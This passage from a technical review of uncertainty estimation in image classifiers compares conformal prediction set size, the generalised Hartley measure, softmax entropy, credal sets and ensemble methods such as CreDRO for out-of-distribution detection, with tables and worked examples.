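| Second-largest p-value | 85.4% | 60.1% | 91.2% | 92.8% | 68.6% |
| Softmax entropy | 85.7% | 59.9% | 92.7% | 94.8% | 68.6% |
| One minus the top probability | 85.5% | 59.9% | 92.1% | 94.1% | 68.6% |
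| Set size, α = 0.01 | 82.8% | 57.4% | 92.1% | 95.4% | 65.3% |
| Set size, α = 0.05 | 53.9% | 50.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 51.6% |
| Set size, α = 0.10 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Set size at α = 0.01 did reasonably well, but the Hartley summary did better on every dataset. At α = 0.10, a common choice in practice, set size was useless.

The Hartley summary also beat softmax entropy on every dataset and in every split, but only by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. Sampling could inflate a single AUROC by 1.5 points, but much of that error cancels in the comparison because both measures rank the same images. A greater concern is that the ten splits reuse one network and one pool of images, so the advantage might not carry over to another network.

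The corruption results are also limited because the test could include corrupted versions of clean images from the calibration set, and such test images were not entirely new.

### Why set size fell to chance

The results for α = 0.05 and 0.10 follow from the network's high accuracy. At α = 0.10, LAC's probability cut-off was so high that no image, clean or shifted, got more than one label. Chau and colleagues added the top label to every empty set, as their credal construction requires. Every set then had one label, so every comparison was a tie and the AUROC was exactly 50%.

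Counting empty sets as size zero lowered the AUROCs to below chance: 29.6% on CIFAR-100, 19.5% on SVHN and 17.2% on Fashion-MNIST. Shifted images got smaller sets than clean ones because the network's predictions for them were flatter, so their top probability more often fell below the cut-off, leaving the set empty.

When every set has a size of zero or one, the AUROC has a simple form. If e is the share of familiar images with empty sets and e′ is the share of OOD images with empty sets, then

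AUROC = ½ + ½(e − e′).

An AUROC of 29.6% therefore means that empty sets were about 41 percentage points more common on CIFAR-100 than on clean images. On Fashion-MNIST, the difference was about 66 points.

The sets did contain useful information about the shift, but smaller sets indicated it, so a user who took a larger set as a sign of uncertainty would have been misled. Treating empty sets as the warning instead would give AUROCs of 70.4% on CIFAR-100 and 82.8% on Fashion-MNIST. Both are still well below the AUROCs for softmax entropy, because the sets divide the images into only two groups.

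At α = 0.05, the error level was probably close to the network's own error rate, so a set of one label was usually enough. The results also varied much more between splits. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of the AUROC was about 2 percentage points, compared with less than 0.3 for the Hartley summary. A small change in the cut-off could decide whether many borderline images got one label or two.

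At a fixed error level α, a more accurate classifier can make set size a worse detector of out-of-distribution data. As accuracy approaches the coverage target, fewer in-distribution images need a second label, and once accuracy exceeds the target, some sets become empty. Lowering α makes the sets larger again, but choosing the best value would require examples of the shifts the user hopes to detect.

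### Other scores and small calibration sets

The AUROC of set size falls all the way to chance only with LAC. The table below compares four conformal scores on CIFAR-100, again after filling empty sets. Softmax entropy does not depend on the conformal score, so its AUROC is 85.7% for all four.

| Score | Set size, α = 0.01 | Set size, α = 0.05 | Set size, α = 0.10 | Generalised Hartley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
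| LAC | 82.8% | 53.9% | 50.0% | 86.2% |
| APS | 83.3% | 71.2% | 65.1% | 85.3% |
| RAPS | 83.2% | 71.2% | 65.1% | 85.4% |
| SAPS | 66.6% | 65.9% | 63.3% | 70.7% |

With all four scores, the AUROC for set size fell as the error level rose. The Hartley summary beat softmax entropy only with LAC. With SAPS, every conformal measure did much worse than the probabilities used to compute it, so applying SAPS removed a lot of information. Chau and colleagues caution that they tested only one setting of SAPS and included its random step.

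Set size was occasionally the best measure for detecting out-of-distribution data. With APS and α = 0.01, its AUROC for detecting Fashion-MNIST was 96.6%, compared with 95.6% for the Hartley summary and 94.8% for softmax entropy.

Set size can be competitive with the second-largest p-value when calibration data are scarce. With APS and 100 calibration examples, set size at α = 0.01 had an average AUROC of 82.2% over the five OOD datasets, compared with 81.4% for the second-largest p-value. With 5,000 examples, set size had 82.7% and the second-largest p-value had 83.5%. P-values from 100 examples come in coarse steps, so using their exact values gains little over applying a single cut-off.

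All the measures in this experiment come from one network's predicted probabilities. None could distinguish the two coins from earlier, but most reached an AUROC of about 85% on CIFAR-100.

### Measures that refit the model

Formability, the change in a label's probability after refitting on it, does distinguish the coins. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested formability variance with five pretrained networks on shifted images, including corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and classes withheld from training. The performance of formability variance varied with the type of shift and was weaker on Gaussian noise. The older regret measure, which uses the same refits, did better on out-of-distribution data, while formability variance did better at finding errors on familiar data.

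The earlier comparison of the two measures suggests that this happens because formability variance must be small when a prediction is confident, while regret can still be high. A confident prediction on an unfamiliar image can therefore have lower formability variance than an uncertain prediction on a familiar one.

The refits leave the image features fixed. If noise moves an image's features into a region where the classifier has plenty of data, refitting barely changes the prediction and both measures stay low. This could explain the poor results on Gaussian noise, although the experiments do not test it.

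### The same predictions as a distribution and as a credal set

Ensembles and Bayesian networks produce several predictions for each input. One can treat these as samples from a second-order distribution or use them to construct a credal set. Many earlier comparisons of the two approaches used a different model for each, so the better result could have come from the better model. To avoid this problem, *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds both representations from the same predictions.

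The second-order distribution gives each member's prediction equal weight. The credal set contains all distributions in which each label's probability lies between the members' lowest and highest predictions for that label. Wang and colleagues calculated three measures of epistemic uncertainty for each representation and compared the results on 14 benchmarks, using six types of model and ten training runs for each configuration.

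Results depended on the combination of representation and measure, and neither representation was better with every measure. The representations differed more in OOD detection than in selective prediction.

The two can disagree. For example, suppose ten networks classify two images, each with two possible labels. For image A, nine networks give the first label a probability of 0.9 and one gives it 0.1. For image B, five networks give it 0.8 and five give it 0.2.

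| Measure | Image A: one dissenter | Image B: even split |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (distribution) | 0.21 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Label-wise variance (distribution) | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Wasserstein distance (distribution) | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Entropy range (credal set) | 0.53 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Generalised Hartley (credal set) | 0.8 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Largest probability gap (credal set) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

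All three distribution measures give image B higher uncertainty, while all three credal measures give image A higher uncertainty. The credal set depends only on the most extreme predictions, so one network with an outlying prediction has the same effect as five such networks.

This helps if only one network's output indicates that an image is unusual, but hurts if one badly trained network disagrees with the others on many ordinary images. Which representation detects OOD images better therefore depends partly on how errors are spread among the networks, so a single benchmark cannot show which is better in general.

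### Ensembles trained for shifted data

Another way to improve OOD detection is to change why the networks disagree. Members of an ordinary ensemble differ mainly in their random starting points. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue that the members' disagreement mostly reflects this randomness. Their method, CreDRO, trains each member under a different assumption about how much future data will differ from the training data.

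Each member of CreDRO's ensemble learns only from a set share of each training batch, made up of the images on which its loss is highest. By default, the members' shares are evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1. With five members and batches of 128 images, the members would learn from the hardest 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 images. Hard images may come from groups that are rare in training but more common in later data, so concentrating on them imitates a distribution shift. CreDRO then forms a credal set from the lowest and highest probabilities that the members assign to each label.

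CreDRO outperformed ordinary ensembles and other credal methods on the paper's OOD benchmarks. Its performance changed little when the smallest share or the spacing between shares varied. These results suggest that training ensemble members for different distribution shifts produces more useful disagreement than varying only their random starting points.

But a batch's hardest examples can be hard because their labels are random. Suppose every training example is a toss of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The member that learns from the whole batch settles on a probability of 0.8 for heads. The member that learns from the hardest half gives tails a lower probability than heads, so that half contains all the tails (20% of the batch) and enough heads to fill the rest (30%). Two fifths of the examples it learns from are therefore tails, and it settles on a probability of 0.6 for heads.

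The credal set then ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, with an entropy range of 0.25 bits, and even unlimited training data would not shrink the set. If the coin's probability of heads cannot change, the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, but CreDRO classifies part of it as epistemic. Wang, Faza and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement under possible shifts, and by that definition the result is reasonable, because a future coin might land heads less often. Their measure is therefore somewhat different from a measure of uncertainty due to limited training data.

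### Prediction sets on noisy images

Credal sets can also affect the size of a prediction set on shifted images. Suppose two networks classify a noisy photograph. One gives "cat" a probability of 1, and the other gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2. Their average is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", so APS with a 90% target returns only "cat". If the second network is right, this set has only 80% coverage.

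A Bernoulli prediction set must reach the coverage target under every distribution in the credal set. Here it would always include "cat" and include "dog" half the time, for an expected size of 1.5 labels. If both networks had predicted (0.9, 0.1), the average would be the same, but one label would be enough. Disagreement caused by noise in the image can therefore enlarge the Bernoulli set without changing the average prediction.

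Javanmardi and colleagues' guarantee that reducing epistemic uncertainty never enlarges a Bernoulli set applies only when one valid credal set lies inside another. Adding noise to a photograph will rarely produce a credal set that fully contains the original one, and the new set may not be valid if all the networks make the same error.

Larger sets on noisy photographs would not isolate epistemic uncertainty either. If both networks predicted (0.8, 0.2), the expected size would again be 1.5 labels, even though the networks agreed.

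### Comparing methods across experiments

These experiments do not show how set size compares with ensembles. Chau and colleagues used a single network, so they could not measure disagreement between networks. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared measures of second-order distributions and credal sets, but not conformal set size. Zargarbashi and colleagues included ensembles, but their conformal measure was the gap between full and split set sizes.

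AUROCs from different experiments are not comparable, because they depend on both the network and the OOD images. A fair comparison would use one ensemble and calculate every measure from its predictions on the same images. Set size and softmax entropy would come from the average prediction, and mutual information and the credal measures from the members' individual predictions. The results would then show any gain in AUROC from measuring disagreement between members.

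### Whether OOD detection measures epistemic uncertainty

Wang, Wang and colleagues justify OOD detection as a test by arguing that a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should not be high for a familiar image just because the image is ambiguous. It should therefore separate familiar from unfamiliar images better than a measure that rises with ambiguity. The argument is sound, but the test can show this advantage only if the familiar data contain enough ambiguous images.

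Suppose a measure confuses the two uncertainties completely. It gives the same high score to every OOD image and every ambiguous familiar image, and a low score to all other images. If a share a of the familiar images is ambiguous, its AUROC is

1 − a/2.

The AUROC is 99% when 2% of the images are ambiguous, nearly that of a perfect measure, but only 75% when half are. On CIFAR-10, about 9% of test images had a vote entropy of at least 0.25 in the earlier count. If these are the ambiguous ones, a complete failure to tell them from out-of-distribution images would lower the AUROC by less than 5 percentage points. This helps explain how softmax entropy can compete with measures designed to capture ignorance.

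A three-class simulation by Zargarbashi and colleagues shows the same confusion at individual inputs. In a further test, they moved an input away from the data along a line where the label was always equally likely to be either of two classes. Scaled softmax entropy rose from 0.69 to 0.99, so it did respond to the lack of data. But a threshold of 0.9 would also flag the point between the three classes, where the entropy was high because the label was random.

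A detector can identify out-of-distribution images without measuring the model's uncertainty. For example, Fashion-MNIST is greyscale and most CIFAR-10 photographs are in colour, so measuring how colourful an image is would separate the two datasets almost perfectly. This measurement doesn't use the classifier, so it would work equally well whether the classifier had been trained on 50,000 photographs or none.

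The reverse error is also possible, because a model is not necessarily ignorant about a shifted image. Chau and colleagues' Hartley summary had an AUROC of 49.9% for the mildest change in brightness and 91.4% for the strongest loss of contrast. A slightly brighter photograph of a dog is still easy to recognise, so a measure of epistemic uncertainty should barely change. A measure that detected every small change in brightness would have a higher AUROC but would be worse at identifying ignorance.

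The test also assumes that every in-distribution image should have low uncertainty. A rare dog breed with few training photographs counts as in-distribution, although the model may have learned little about it. A measure that correctly assigns high uncertainty to such images gets a lower AUROC as a result.

A better test would vary both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It would report results separately for familiar images with ambiguous labels, familiar images with few similar training examples, and unfamiliar images. Zargarbashi and colleagues' simulation comes close to this.

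### When second-order methods fail on unfamiliar inputs

Second-order methods can represent ignorance, but their estimates may still be wrong where training data are missing. In the same simulation, the model's predictions became nearly flat far from the data, even though an input's position determined its label there. Several such models would agree on nearly flat predictions, so their mutual information would be close to zero and the usual decomposition would classify almost all of the uncertainty as aleatoric.

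Softmax entropy would detect such an input better than disagreement would, but only because these models happen to give flat predictions on it. If they all assigned high probability to the same wrong label, both measures would be low.

The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is also unreliable in such cases. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), who argue that aleatoric uncertainty cannot be quantified unless epistemic uncertainty is sufficiently low. An ensemble estimates the aleatoric uncertainty at an input by averaging the entropy of its members' predictions. If those predictions are wrong because the members lack data, the aleatoric estimate is wrong too, and so is the epistemic estimate obtained by subtracting it from the total.

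Evidential networks, which are trained to output a second-order distribution directly, without an ensemble, have a related problem. Wang, Faza and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jürgens and colleagues that compared these distributions with how much an ordinary network's predictions vary when it is trained on new samples of data. The evidential networks' confidence bounds differed substantially from those of this reference.

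An evidential network could have a high AUROC even if its uncertainty estimates were the wrong size, because AUROC measures only whether OOD images get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Multiplying every estimate by ten, for example, would not change the ranking. Comparing the network with retrained networks also checks the size of its estimates, but only for the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from a limited sample.
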